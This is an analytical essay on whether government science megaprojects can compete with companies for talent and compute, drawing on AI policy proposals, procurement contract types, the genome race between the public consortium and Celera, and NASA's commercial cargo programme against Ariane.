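# Can publicly funded science megaprojects outcompete private rivals for talent and compute?

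## What it means for a public project to compete with companies

Governments have paid for many of the largest projects in science and technology, including the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and most of the sequencing of the human genome. Some had no domestic competitor, while others competed with companies that wanted the same result, hired from the same pool of scientists and bought the same machines. The public project did not always win.

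Artificial intelligence has revived the question. Some politicians, researchers and journalists now want a public body to build the most capable AI systems, though they disagree about what kind of body. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the existing firms. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* instead proposes a joint European effort, named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, arguing that the necessary investment is too large to make alone. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended that the country race to advanced AI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

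A public project would start at a disadvantage, because companies pay the highest salaries in the field and hold most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the private sector held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. A government that wants the lead has to outbid companies for people and machines or use its legal powers against those companies.

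### The terms

A public megaproject is a science or technology project that costs roughly a billion dollars or more, has one stated goal, and draws most of its money from one or more governments. The threshold follows *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2017), which uses "megaproject" for complex ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more and take many years. It also suits AI, since Public AI's *Airbus for AI* lists a $500 million public data centre among the national efforts too small to compete meaningfully with the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

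A consortium is a project that several governments or public institutes own and steer together. CERN is the usual model. Its founding convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation, with legal immunities and direct contributions from governments. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that this gives CERN more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have.

A private rival is a company that pursues the same technical goal with mainly private money. It can be hard to tell whether a project's funding is mainly private. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it starts with more than €1 billion, and private partners have committed €800 million over five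 years. On cash alone, EFAI is mostly private. But the participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, that access would be worth €1 billion in total, which would make EFAI a public megaproject. At €1 an hour, it is much less clear whether EFAI would count as public or private.

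Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it depends on the number and speed of the chips. EFAI's planned allocation equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, but some chips are much faster than others. Analysts therefore count chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed with that of the H100, a chip the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. In Epoch AI's data, 300,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips count as roughly 680,000 H100-equivalents.

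Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This makes it hard to plan a public project, since a laboratory that takes three years to match today's best model will have matched a three-year-old model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European project would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. A project that acquired the same hardware in 2029 would be far behind them.

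### What a state can do

A state can compete most directly by building in its own laboratories, with its own staff and equipment. *AI-for-Science*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, comes close to this by calling on the US government to build an AI platform for science, led by the Department of Energy but with private partners.

States that build through a consortium share the cost, as CERN's members do for its particle accelerators, but they also have to agree on what to build.

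A state can pay companies to do the building. In July 2026, the European Union offered €10 billion to firms that would build seven "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It hoped to attract another €20 billion of private money (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). In this arrangement, the government is a customer or an investor, and the companies keep much of the know-how.

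Finally, a state can give its project legal exclusivity by forbidding everyone else to build. It can do this alongside any of the other approaches. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for instance, reserved the production of fissile material for the federal government.

People who argue about "a CERN for AI" or "a Manhattan Project for AI" often leave open which of these they have in mind. The same label could cover a programme that funds the existing AI companies and one that shuts them down. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage concedes that both labels could refer to various things and is unsure whether to keep using the CERN one. The congressional commission's proposal was also vague. It stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy, as Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

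Mixtures are also common. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a megaproject, run by the United States and its allies in partnership with companies, with a ban on advanced chip imports by states that lack certified regulation of frontier AI. The ban would hold back competitors outside the alliance without affecting companies inside it.

Nationalisation needs separate treatment because it can change only who owns a company. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a free-market critique, separates "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the firm, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50% public stake in the large AI companies. Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits and perhaps a say in decisions, but the same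 engineers would still work at the same competing firms. Consolidation goes further by bringing privately held chips or staff into one project, so the state need not buy or hire new ones. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that a pause combined with a merger of all the companies is one of the few versions of a CERN for AI that would materially improve safety, but that it is probably unrealistic.

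### Four things people call winning

At the close of a Paris conference in December 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said of Europe's position in AI that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Finishing first is one of several things winning could mean for a public project, and it is not always the one governments care about most.

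A public project can also win by reaching the goal for less money, even if it gets there later. Cost comparisons need care because companies often build on research that the public has already paid for. Public projects also often have duties that a company would refuse, such as training students and spreading work among member states.

A public project can also win by setting the terms on which people use the result: who gets access, at what price and under what safety conditions. It can sometimes do this without finishing first, because a company will struggle to charge much for a product if a public project gives away something close to it. People who want public control of AI on grounds of safety or fairness care most about these terms, and finishing first matters to them only as a means of setting them.

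The last meaning is keeping the best people and equipment after the project reaches its goal. Staff can leave and machines can age. A government may accept that if the goal was a single achievement, such as a first Moon landing. The loss would be more serious in AI, because each leading model soon has a successor, and an organisation that cannot build the next one can no longer compete.

EFAI's founders have put most weight on the last two. The Élysée announcement refers to open science, anchoring AI talent in Europe, and research "beyond large language models", the type of system behind today's chatbots. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, by contrast, describes a laboratory for frontier models that should start work in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI could achieve its founders' stated aims without catching the leading companies, though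 a reader of the trade press might reasonably judge it by whether it catches them.

Supercomputers show how public projects can win on one measure and lose on another. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines for AI, including Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but they did not keep the best equipment. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power grows by 50% a year. Many of the public machines did the scientific work their owners bought them for, but companies had a growing commercial reason to buy more.

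### Who pays when the work costs more than planned

When a state pays companies to build, the contract determines who loses money if the estimate is wrong. It also affects which companies are willing to bid.

Under a cost-plus contract, the state repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays a set sum, often in instalments as the contractor reaches agreed milestones. In an advance purchase, the state promises to buy a product that does not yet exist or that a regulator has not yet approved. The company must fund development unless the state pays a deposit.

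Suppose a company and a government agency expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on $8 million for the company's profit. The job ends up costing $150 million.

| Arrangement | State pays | Company's result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, with an $8 million fixed fee | $158 million | $8 million profit |
| Fixed price of $108 million | $108 million | $42 million loss |
| Fixed-price incentive, with a $125 million ceiling | $125 million | $25 million loss |
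| Advance purchase for $108 million, product works | $108 million | $42 million loss, before other sales |
| Advance purchase for $108 million, product fails | Nothing | $150 million loss |

The cost-plus row applies only if the agency agrees to keep paying. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the main US rules on government purchasing, a cost-plus contract includes an estimate of the total cost, and a contractor that spends beyond it without approval does so at its own risk. The agency can therefore refuse to pay the extra $50 million, but it would be left with an unfinished job, so most agencies will be tempted to pay. The fee stays at $8 million. US law forbids contracts in which the fee is a percentage of the cost, because the company would then earn more by spending more. An 8% fee would have risen to $12 million here.

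The incentive contract in the third row is a compromise. The two sides agree on a target cost, a target profit, a formula for adjusting the profit and a ceiling on the price. If they split overruns equally, the formula alone would make the state pay $133 million, but the ceiling limits the payment to $125 million and the company pays the rest.

Fixed-price contracts are now the default in US government policy. Since Executive Order 14402 of 30 April 2026, the head of an agency has had to approve a written justification for most large contracts of other kinds, starting at $35 million for NASA and $100 million for the Defense Department. Research and development contracts are exempt from this requirement, as is development work on major systems before production. The exemption makes sense because nobody can reliably price something that has never been built. Officials may use cost-plus contracts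 only where they cannot define the work well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate its cost accurately enough, and much of any megaproject fits that description.

A fixed price also protects the state only as long as the company can bear the loss. A small firm facing a $42 million loss may go bankrupt or walk away, leaving the state without the product and perhaps without a second supplier. A company that can sell the same product to other customers at a profit of $60 million would still be $18 million ahead after that loss, so it may accept terms that would ruin a firm that sells only to the government.

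### What to ask of each project

Whether a public project faces rivals therefore depends largely on who else would pay for the product. If there are many likely buyers, companies can raise private money against future sales, and the project should expect rivals. If the state is the only customer, the project will have few rivals, but few companies will bid for work that requires them to take on risk. EFAI's founders place it in a gap between these two cases, with projects that are too long-term for venture capital alone and need more computing power than academic laboratories have. That gap will last only while the big AI companies don't pursue such research.

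Each of these projects has also needed equipment that few firms could make, and a public body that buys from the same supplier as its rivals may have to wait in the same queue. The supplier may also have its own interests. AMD, one of EFAI's founding partners, also sells chips to private AI companies. Money does not always solve the problem. Europe does not make many of the components that data centres need, and McNeil reported that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times what it does in the United States and China.

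Competing for talent also involves where staff come from and where they go next. A project may borrow scientists from universities, hire them from companies or train its own, and they may later return to their previous employers, stay on or join a competitor. The Centre for Future Generations expects that building Europe's own models would attract top talent. That may be true if researchers choose employers for their computing resources and the freedom they offer, but if salary matters most, a public laboratory could end up training people for its private rivals.

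Any comparison must also consider whether rivals were allowed at all. A project with legal exclusivity has no domestic competitors, so its success is weak evidence that public bodies can outcompete companies. It may still be good evidence of how fast a state can gather people and equipment when nobody may bid against it. Exclusivity also makes bad technical choices harder to detect. The R Street Institute objects that under nationalisation officials would have to decide which technical solutions to develop, a choice that competition among firms would otherwise settle. If the officials chose badly, there would be no domestic rival to compare their results against.

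## The human genome: a public consortium against Celera, 1998 to 2003

From 1998 to 2001, a public consortium and a company, Celera, raced to read the same three billion letters of human DNA. Neither had an exclusive legal right to do this, and both bought the same model of sequencing machine, so the race is a fairly good test of public against private organisation. However, the result is hard to judge because Celera used the consortium's data.

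### From a 15-year plan to a three-year race

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing a genome means working out their order. The US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 with a 15-year, $3 billion plan. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and eventually China took part, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, supported the British work.

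By the spring of 1998, the project's scientists had mapped the genome in detail but sequenced only about 3% of it. *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998), an article in the Energy Department's newsletter *Human Genome News*, put that year's expected output at around 200 million finished letters. At that pace, sequencing the rest would have taken more than 14 years.

On 9 May 1998, Perkin-Elmer (1998), an American maker of laboratory instruments, announced a new company that would substantially complete the human genome sequence in three years. J. Craig Venter, a biologist who ran a non-profit genome institute, would lead it. The company, soon named Celera Genomics, expected to have more sequencing capacity than the rest of the world combined. Human Genome News put the cost at $300 million, while CBS News reported an estimate of perhaps $200 million, compared with $3 billion for the public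 project.

That comparison was too favorable to Celera, because the public budget had to pay for a highly accurate finished sequence, whereas Energy Department and NIH managers expected something closer to a rough draft from the company. Celera also planned to use collections of DNA fragments that the public project was producing. By June 2000, Venter was saying that the parent company had invested more than $1 billion in Celera and in developing its new sequencing machine.

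The public side responded within days. According to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding for the Sanger Centre, the main British laboratory, and raised the centre's target from one-sixth of the genome to one-third. The consortium's leaders moved their deadline up from 2005 to 2003. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, they also asked for more money and prioritized a rough draft.

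It is less clear how much of this Celera caused. Many observers credited the company's entry, but the Wellcome Trust was already considering an application from the Sanger Centre to speed up when the company was announced. The new machines would also have made everyone faster.

The consortium's laboratories, spread over six countries, nearly matched the capacity of Celera's single plant, which had been expected to outproduce them all. Francis Collins, who led the consortium, said in June 2000 that its laboratories could sequence 1,000 letters a second around the clock, or about 86 million a day. Celera's plant produced 175,000 fragments a day with an average usable length of 543 letters, or about 95 million letters a day.

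Collins and Venter announced their results together, with President Clinton at the White House on 26 June 2000, partly because the White House had pressed them to settle their differences. Neither side had a complete genome. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), Collins reports that the consortium had sequenced 85% of the genome, and Venter announces Celera's first assembly. Both teams published drafts in February 2001, the consortium in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, while the consortium continued and declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

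### Two ways to put the pieces together

Sequencing machines then could read only 500 to 750 letters of DNA at a time, so both sides used "shotgun" sequencing. They broke DNA into random overlapping fragments, read the fragments, and used a computer to join those whose ends matched.

Repeated sequences make this difficult. If a genome read START window NORTH window SOUTH window END, without the spaces, and a machine could read at most seven letters at a time, no fragment could include "window" and the letters on both sides of it, because that takes eight. Swapping NORTH and SOUTH would therefore produce exactly the same fragments, so the computer could not determine their order. It might also merge the three copies of "window" into one and leave out the letters between them.

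The consortium handled repeats by mapping the genome before sequencing it, a method called hierarchical shotgun. Its scientists cut the genome into long overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters and grew copies of each in bacteria. They worked out where each piece belonged and picked a set that covered the genome. Then they shredded each piece separately, read the fragments, reassembled the piece and joined it to its neighbours. In the toy genome, one piece might be STARTwindowNORTH and the next NORTHwindowSOUTH. Each piece contains only one "window", so its fragments can't be mixed up with those from another copy, and the map gives the order of the pieces.

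Celera's method, whole-genome shotgun, did not use this preliminary map. *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (Venter, Adams and colleagues, 2001) describes how Celera broke the entire genome into pieces of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters and read both ends of each piece. Celera's software compared every read with every other and joined those that fitted together without any competing match. It set aside stretches with suspiciously many reads, which were probably several copies of a repeat stacked together.

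The paired ends then served much of the purpose of a map. Two reads from the same piece lie a known distance apart, so they can link the stretches on either side of a repeat. In the toy genome, a 16-letter piece that starts with START and ends with NORTH shows that NORTH comes before SOUTH. If SOUTH came first, a piece running from START to NORTH would be 27 letters long. Celera called the linked stretches scaffolds and used known landmarks to place them on the chromosomes.

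Venter's team had used this approach on a bacterium with 1.8 million letters in 1995. Celera tested it on the fruit fly, in collaboration with a public project at Berkeley, before starting on human DNA. But repeats make up only about 3% of the assembled part of the fruit fly genome, and a far larger share of the human genome.

The consortium's leaders had considered and rejected the method. Mapping and preparing the pieces accounted for less than 10% of total sequencing costs, so skipping the map could save little on a draft. They feared skipping it would make a finished sequence much more expensive.

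### The same machines, very different computers

Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent company, could profit whichever side won, because its Applied Biosystems division sold the new sequencer, the ABI PRISM 3700, to both Celera and the public laboratories. Celera ran 300 of them, according to *The Celera paper* (2001), and each needed only about 15 minutes of hands-on work a day. Celera's launch gave public laboratories a reason to buy more machines from Perkin-Elmer, much as AI chip makers gain when their customers race each other. The consortium could hardly have caught up so quickly if Perkin-Elmer had reserved the machine for Celera.

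The two sides differed much more in computing. Celera used over 600 Compaq Alpha processors to assemble its genome, according to a company announcement carried by ITWeb (2000). People at the time described its cluster as the most powerful in civilian use. Just finding all the overlaps between reads took 40 four-processor machines four to five days.

The consortium had barely planned for this stage. *The Meaning of the Life Script* explains that the consortium's leaders saw no need for complex assembly software because they had a map of overlapping pieces. By the spring of 2000 they had hundreds of thousands of separate stretches of sequence and no good way to join them before the White House announcement.

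David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, got 100 Dell PCs, most of them meant for students. He later compared the PCs to "100 cell phones". Jim Kent, a graduate student, wrote 10,000 lines of code in about a month. According to UC Santa Cruz's *A visionary, a genius, and the human genome* (2015), Kent completed the assembly on 22 June 2000, three days before Celera completed its own.

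Kent's code was clever, but the PCs were enough largely because the consortium's laboratories had already mapped some 30,000 long pieces and partly assembled most of them. His program, GigAssembler, had to merge and order the results, a much smaller job than comparing tens of millions of reads with one another. The public side had in effect paid for mapping instead of the computing that Celera bought. Besides the PCs, the consortium had Compaq machines at the Sanger Centre and the Whitehead Institute, a large American sequencing centre.

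The first public assemblies were incomplete. *Working Drafts Produced by GigAssembler* lists one from data of 24 May 2000 that covered 70% of the genome and one from data of 15 June that covered 82%. Coverage reached 90% by December. The pieces were also less reliably ordered than Celera's. When Celera's scientists later checked the December draft against a nearly finished genome, about 9% of the matching sequence conflicted with the rest of its scaffold, compared with 0.7% and 1.4% for Celera's two published assemblies.

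### Whom Celera hired

Celera took the core of its team from Venter's non-profit, The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), which had 170 faculty and staff in 1998. At the White House, Venter said he had begun the work with Hamilton Smith, Mark Adams, Gene Myers and Granger Sutton, and described them as essentially the team that had pioneered the method at TIGR.

Perkin-Elmer kept about 80% of Celera and gave the rest, as shares and options, to TIGR, Venter, and other managers and employees. A university or government laboratory could not offer equity. But Celera did not need to hire many scientists away from the consortium. It trained about 65 production staff to run the sequencing line, while more than 1,000 researchers worked on the public side. It most needed a few people who knew how to assemble a genome without a map, and Venter already employed several of them.

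Public money had helped form that team. Smith told Gitschier in *A Half-Century of Inspiration* that he had received one of the early public genome grants to measure the genome of *Haemophilus*. TIGR later sequenced a *Haemophilus* species in its first demonstration of the whole-genome method.

Celera had quickly gathered people with rare skills for one job, and many of them left for universities when its business changed. Venter stepped down as president in January 2002, as the company turned towards pharmaceuticals. By 2004, Myers was at Berkeley, Adams was at Case Western Reserve University, and other members of the assembly group had moved to universities in Canada, France and Germany.

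### Did Celera assemble the genome on its own?

Celera first planned to read enough fragments to cover the genome ten times. It cut this to about five and made up some of the difference with public data. Company officials said this saved about $60 million and that the original plan would have worked, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*. Eric Lander, who led the Whitehead Institute's sequencing centre, said it had not worked.

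In March 2002, three leaders of the consortium, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, pointed out in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that Celera had never published an assembly made from its own data alone. Celera had cut the consortium's partly assembled stretches into artificial 550-letter reads and fed them to its software along with its own reads. The artificial reads were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half, so they left none of the gaps that real random reads leave. The software could therefore, in principle, reassemble the consortium's work.

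They tested this on chromosome 22, which the consortium had already finished. They measured the result by N50, the length for which half of the assembled sequence lies in unbroken stretches at least that long. Evenly spaced reads that covered the chromosome twice gave much longer stretches than random reads that covered it five times.

Two weeks later, Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that the test was too easy. Chromosome 22 is about 1% of the genome, and its sequence was clean. Most of the public data Celera used was rough draft with errors, so the software had to accept imperfect matches. This makes near-identical repeats much harder to tell apart, especially with the other 99% of the genome mixed in. Myers and colleagues reran the test under those conditions.

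| Simulated reads | Run by | N50, in letters |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, random, five-fold | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 |
| Chromosome 22, even, two-fold | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 |
| Same, only perfect matches accepted | Myers and colleagues | 2,488,500 |
| Same, matches may differ by 6% | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 |
| Same, mixed with all the public data | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 |
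| All the public data, even, two-fold | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 |

The reply shows that Celera's software did more than rebuild the public genome. Stretches of 6,800 letters are far shorter than a chromosome, so Celera needed its paired reads to put them in order. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million letters, compared with 0.27 million for the consortium.

The reply makes a weaker case that Celera's assembly was independent of the public data. Even in the harder test, chromosome 22 was assembled into longer stretches than the consortium's scientists got from five-fold random reads, although the two teams used different software. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of Celera's assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method. They did not answer a second charge, that Celera had relied on public maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes.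 For the version used in its biological analysis, Celera had also used those maps to help group the data by region before assembling it.

Better evidence on Celera's method came later. In December 2001, the company reassembled its own reads with improved software, adding only about 104,000 public read pairs from the ends of long pieces of DNA. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) compared the result with the nearly finished public sequence. Celera's scaffolds spanned 96% of the public sequence, and 97% of the matching sequence had the same order and orientation in both. About half of what was missing involved large, nearly identical duplications, which the consortium's method handled better.

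Celera's method could produce a good draft of the human genome almost without public data. But Celera had not shown this when it announced its first assembly in June 2000, or when it published in February 2001. It relied on the public consortium's data, which anyone was free to use. Without that data it could not have met those dates or saved the $60 million, so I would not count the draft as a private victory on speed or cost.

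### Selling what the consortium gave away

Celera could use the public data because the public laboratories each posted their sequence online within 24 hours, free to all. The heads of the largest ones had adopted this rule, known as the Bermuda principles, at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996. The practice came from an earlier project on a roundworm. *The Bermuda Triangle* quotes a proposal by John Sulston and Robert Waterston to post any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters immediately after checking. Laboratories that held data back could expect it to count against them when they next applied for grants.

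Celera promised to release its data every three months. When the consortium's scientists objected, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". The company later dropped the quarterly releases.

The consortium's daily data releases helped Celera build its product but also reduced the product's value, because customers no longer had to buy the genes that the consortium had posted. By 2001, everyone involved knew that the consortium would sequence all of Celera's genes by 2003, so Celera was largely selling a head start of at most two years. Some customers still paid for it, with drug companies reportedly paying $5 million to $15 million a year and universities and non-profit institutes $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Venter said the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it".

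Early posting probably also made genes harder to patent, which some scholars think was one of the rule's aims. Celera applied for many gene patents but failed to get most of them.

The rule would have had much less effect if the consortium had stopped when Celera did. Free access to the remaining genes depended on governments and the Wellcome Trust paying for two more years of sequencing after the February 2001 papers, when both sides had already made headlines.

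### What Celera's rights did to later research

The economist Heidi Williams used the two-year gap to measure the harm done by private control of the data. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), she identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the 27,882 then known, that only Celera had sequenced in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data on these genes for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Each gene became free to use once the consortium sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

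Williams first compared these genes with others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. The comparison is not quite fair because the consortium had deliberately targeted some medically important genes early, which left Celera with less promising ones.

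Williams addresses that problem with two further tests. In the first, she followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose once Celera's rights ended. In the second, she compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier publication counts did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the two groups should have been equally promising. The genes freed in 2003 had fewer known links to human traits and diseases, and they had still not caught up years later. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

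This is good evidence that even brief private control can do lasting harm, but it does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company's entry led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, every gene benefited, while the harm fell on 6% of them, so even a modest speed-up could outweigh it. Williams makes the same reservation and suggests that a government could have had both faster sequencing and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to put its genes in the public domain.

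Some dispute that the race helped. Maher reported in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* that the geneticist Philip Green argued competition encouraged shortcuts that might compromise the final sequence. The consortium did switch to a rough draft after Celera appeared, but it later finished the sequence.

### Who builds the sequencers

The companies that made sequencing machines ended up with the lead in sequencing technology, ahead of both the consortium and Celera. They had been important from the beginning. In 1986, Leroy Hood and co-workers described how to label DNA with fluorescent dyes so that a computer could read it. Applied Biosystems brought out the first automated sequencer a year later, and the consortium came to depend on the company's machines.

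After 2003, the US government helped pay for the next generation of sequencing machines. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which had led much of the American effort, gave grants to companies and universities to make sequencing cheaper. The recipients included two American start-ups, 454 Life Sciences and Pacific Biosciences. The institute did not try to build a national sequencing machine.

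Sequencing machines became much faster after the race. Celera had needed 300 machines and nine months to produce its human genome data. Venter's later company, Human Longevity, bought 20 sequencers from Illumina and planned to sequence 40,000 genomes a year with them, according to The Scientist.

Newer machines could also read stretches of DNA long enough to cross many of the repeats that had troubled both sides. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) filled in the regions that the consortium had left open in 2003. Researchers from public institutions led the work, using machines from Pacific Biosciences and the British company Oxford Nanopore. Their co-authors included Gene Myers, who had helped write Celera's assembly software, and Michael Hunkapiller, who had run Applied Biosystems when it sold sequencers to both sides.

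## Space launch: NASA, Ariane and SpaceX

A public project that leads the launch business has to defend its lead against each new rocket, because satellite owners keep buying launches, whereas scientists needed to sequence the human genome only once. Since the 1980s, the lead in commercial launch has passed from American rockets to Europe's Ariane, which governments paid to develop, and then to SpaceX, a private company that NASA helped grow. Over the same years, NASA built its own Moon rocket by older methods, which allows a comparison between two ways of spending the agency's money.

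### The Shuttle and Ariane

NASA conceived the Space Shuttle, which first flew in April 1981, as a cheap and reliable launcher for government and commercial satellites. US policy was to move nearly all American satellites onto the Shuttle, and the makers of expendable rockets, which fly only once, wound down production. NASA also charged commercial customers much less than a flight cost, so any private American launcher had to compete with a subsidised one.

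The country therefore had little else to fly when the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA tried to keep its commercial customers, but President Reagan banned commercial payloads from the Shuttle that August, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of its later cargo programme. American manufacturers went back to building expendable rockets.

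The member states of the European Space Agency developed the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, with France paying the largest share. Governments paid for each new version, but Arianespace, a company owned by the French space agency and European manufacturers, had to find customers for the launches. In the 1990s it launched at least about half of the world's commercial satellites.

Ariane is a clear case of a state-backed consortium beating private firms, although its American competitors were also selling rockets descended from government missiles. It suited the market well because its engineers designed it for communications satellites and it could carry two at once. Its launch site in French Guiana is also close to the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket the most help. Marc Timm, a NASA official, told Hackler that the United States had dominated the launch market in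 the 1980s, but that by 2011 the US government was the only buyer of American launches.

### How NASA paid for a cargo service

In 2004, a year after a second Shuttle accident, President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle once the International Space Station was complete. NASA then needed another way to supply the station. Its main effort was Constellation, a programme of new government rockets and capsules. NASA also made what some staff called a "side bet" by setting aside $500 million for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), which would help companies develop their own cargo ships.

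NASA opened the competition in January 2006 by describing the service it wanted, without specifying the size of the vehicle, the number of flights or the launch site. It hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, to help judge the business plans, and Marty told NASA's engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability. That August, NASA promised $278 million to SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded four years earlier, and $206 million to another start-up, Rocketplane Kistler.

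Each company agreed with NASA on a list of milestones, such as a design review, an engine test or a flight, and a fixed payment for each. NASA paid only after the company completed the milestone, so the company bore any overrun. The companies owned their vehicles and kept most of the intellectual property. They also had to put in private money, and NASA placed the fundraising milestones early in the programme so that it could withdraw before spending much.

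Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise its share of the funding, so NASA ended their agreement in October 2007 after paying the company about $32 million. NASA gave $170 million of the remaining money to Orbital Sciences, an established company, which developed the Antares rocket and the Cygnus cargo ship.

In December 2008, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX had reached orbit once, three months earlier, after three failures with its small Falcon 1 rocket. The larger Falcon 9, which would carry the cargo, first flew in June 2010. The orders were worth far more than the development money, and both companies could show them to investors.

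SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in May 2012, more than two and a half years after its original target. NASA did not have to pay for the delay, but its contribution to SpaceX still rose by 42%, to $396 million. The extra $118 million was mostly for more tests to reduce risk. Congress had added $300 million to the programme because NASA by then depended on it. SpaceX put in about $454 million. Orbital spent $590 million of its own money and received $425 million from governments.

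The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, counts 55 commercial cargo missions to the station since then and more than 75 people flown on commercial rockets.

### What Falcon 9 cost, and what NASA expected

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) compares SpaceX's spending on the rocket with the cost predicted by NASA's own model. It gives two rounds of results, in 2010 dollars.

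| | Traditional NASA programme | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2010 | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, 2011 | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| What SpaceX spent | – | About $390 million |

NASA's revised estimate was that a traditional programme would have cost about 3.5 times what SpaceX spent on Falcon 9. The popular claim that SpaceX built the rocket for a tenth of what NASA would have spent comes from the first row, which predates the revision. After visiting the company, NASA's analysts allowed for more off-the-shelf hardware and more technology carried over from Falcon 1. Their estimate for a traditional programme fell by almost two-thirds, even though the new version included two test rockets instead of one.

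The gap between the two revised estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. For the commercial case, the analysts set the model's inputs to reflect no government oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team, so they assumed many of the advantages they were trying to measure. They also left the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for surprises out of the commercial estimate, which accounts for about half the gap. NASA acknowledged in a separate presentation that the model's database contained no commercial projects.

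SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. According to Zapata in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, NASA verified that SpaceX spent $390 million, including $90 million on Falcon 1. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* gives a total of $800 million, which also covers launch sites, a factory, five Falcon 1 flights and the first flight of the Dragon cargo ship. Even that total is well below the revised traditional estimate.

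SpaceX attributed its low costs to a small workforce, few layers of management and making parts itself. It estimated that each dollar of work cost $3 to $5 when subcontracted, because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. NASA never did a detailed analysis of the cost gap, so nobody knows how much each factor contributed.

### Ariane loses its market

SpaceX first launched a large commercial communications satellite in December 2013, at an advertised launch price of around $60 million. Arianespace responded by increasing how much Ariane could lift, to lower the cost per satellite, but SpaceX took much of its business within a few years.

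NASA also gained from the competition when it bought from other companies. One example is the Atlas V, a rocket sold by a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The NASA inspector general's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract* (2023) reports that the rocket's basic price rose by about $50 million after the two companies stopped competing with each other and NASA moved to a new contract, then fell by about $30 million once SpaceX could bid with Falcon 9.

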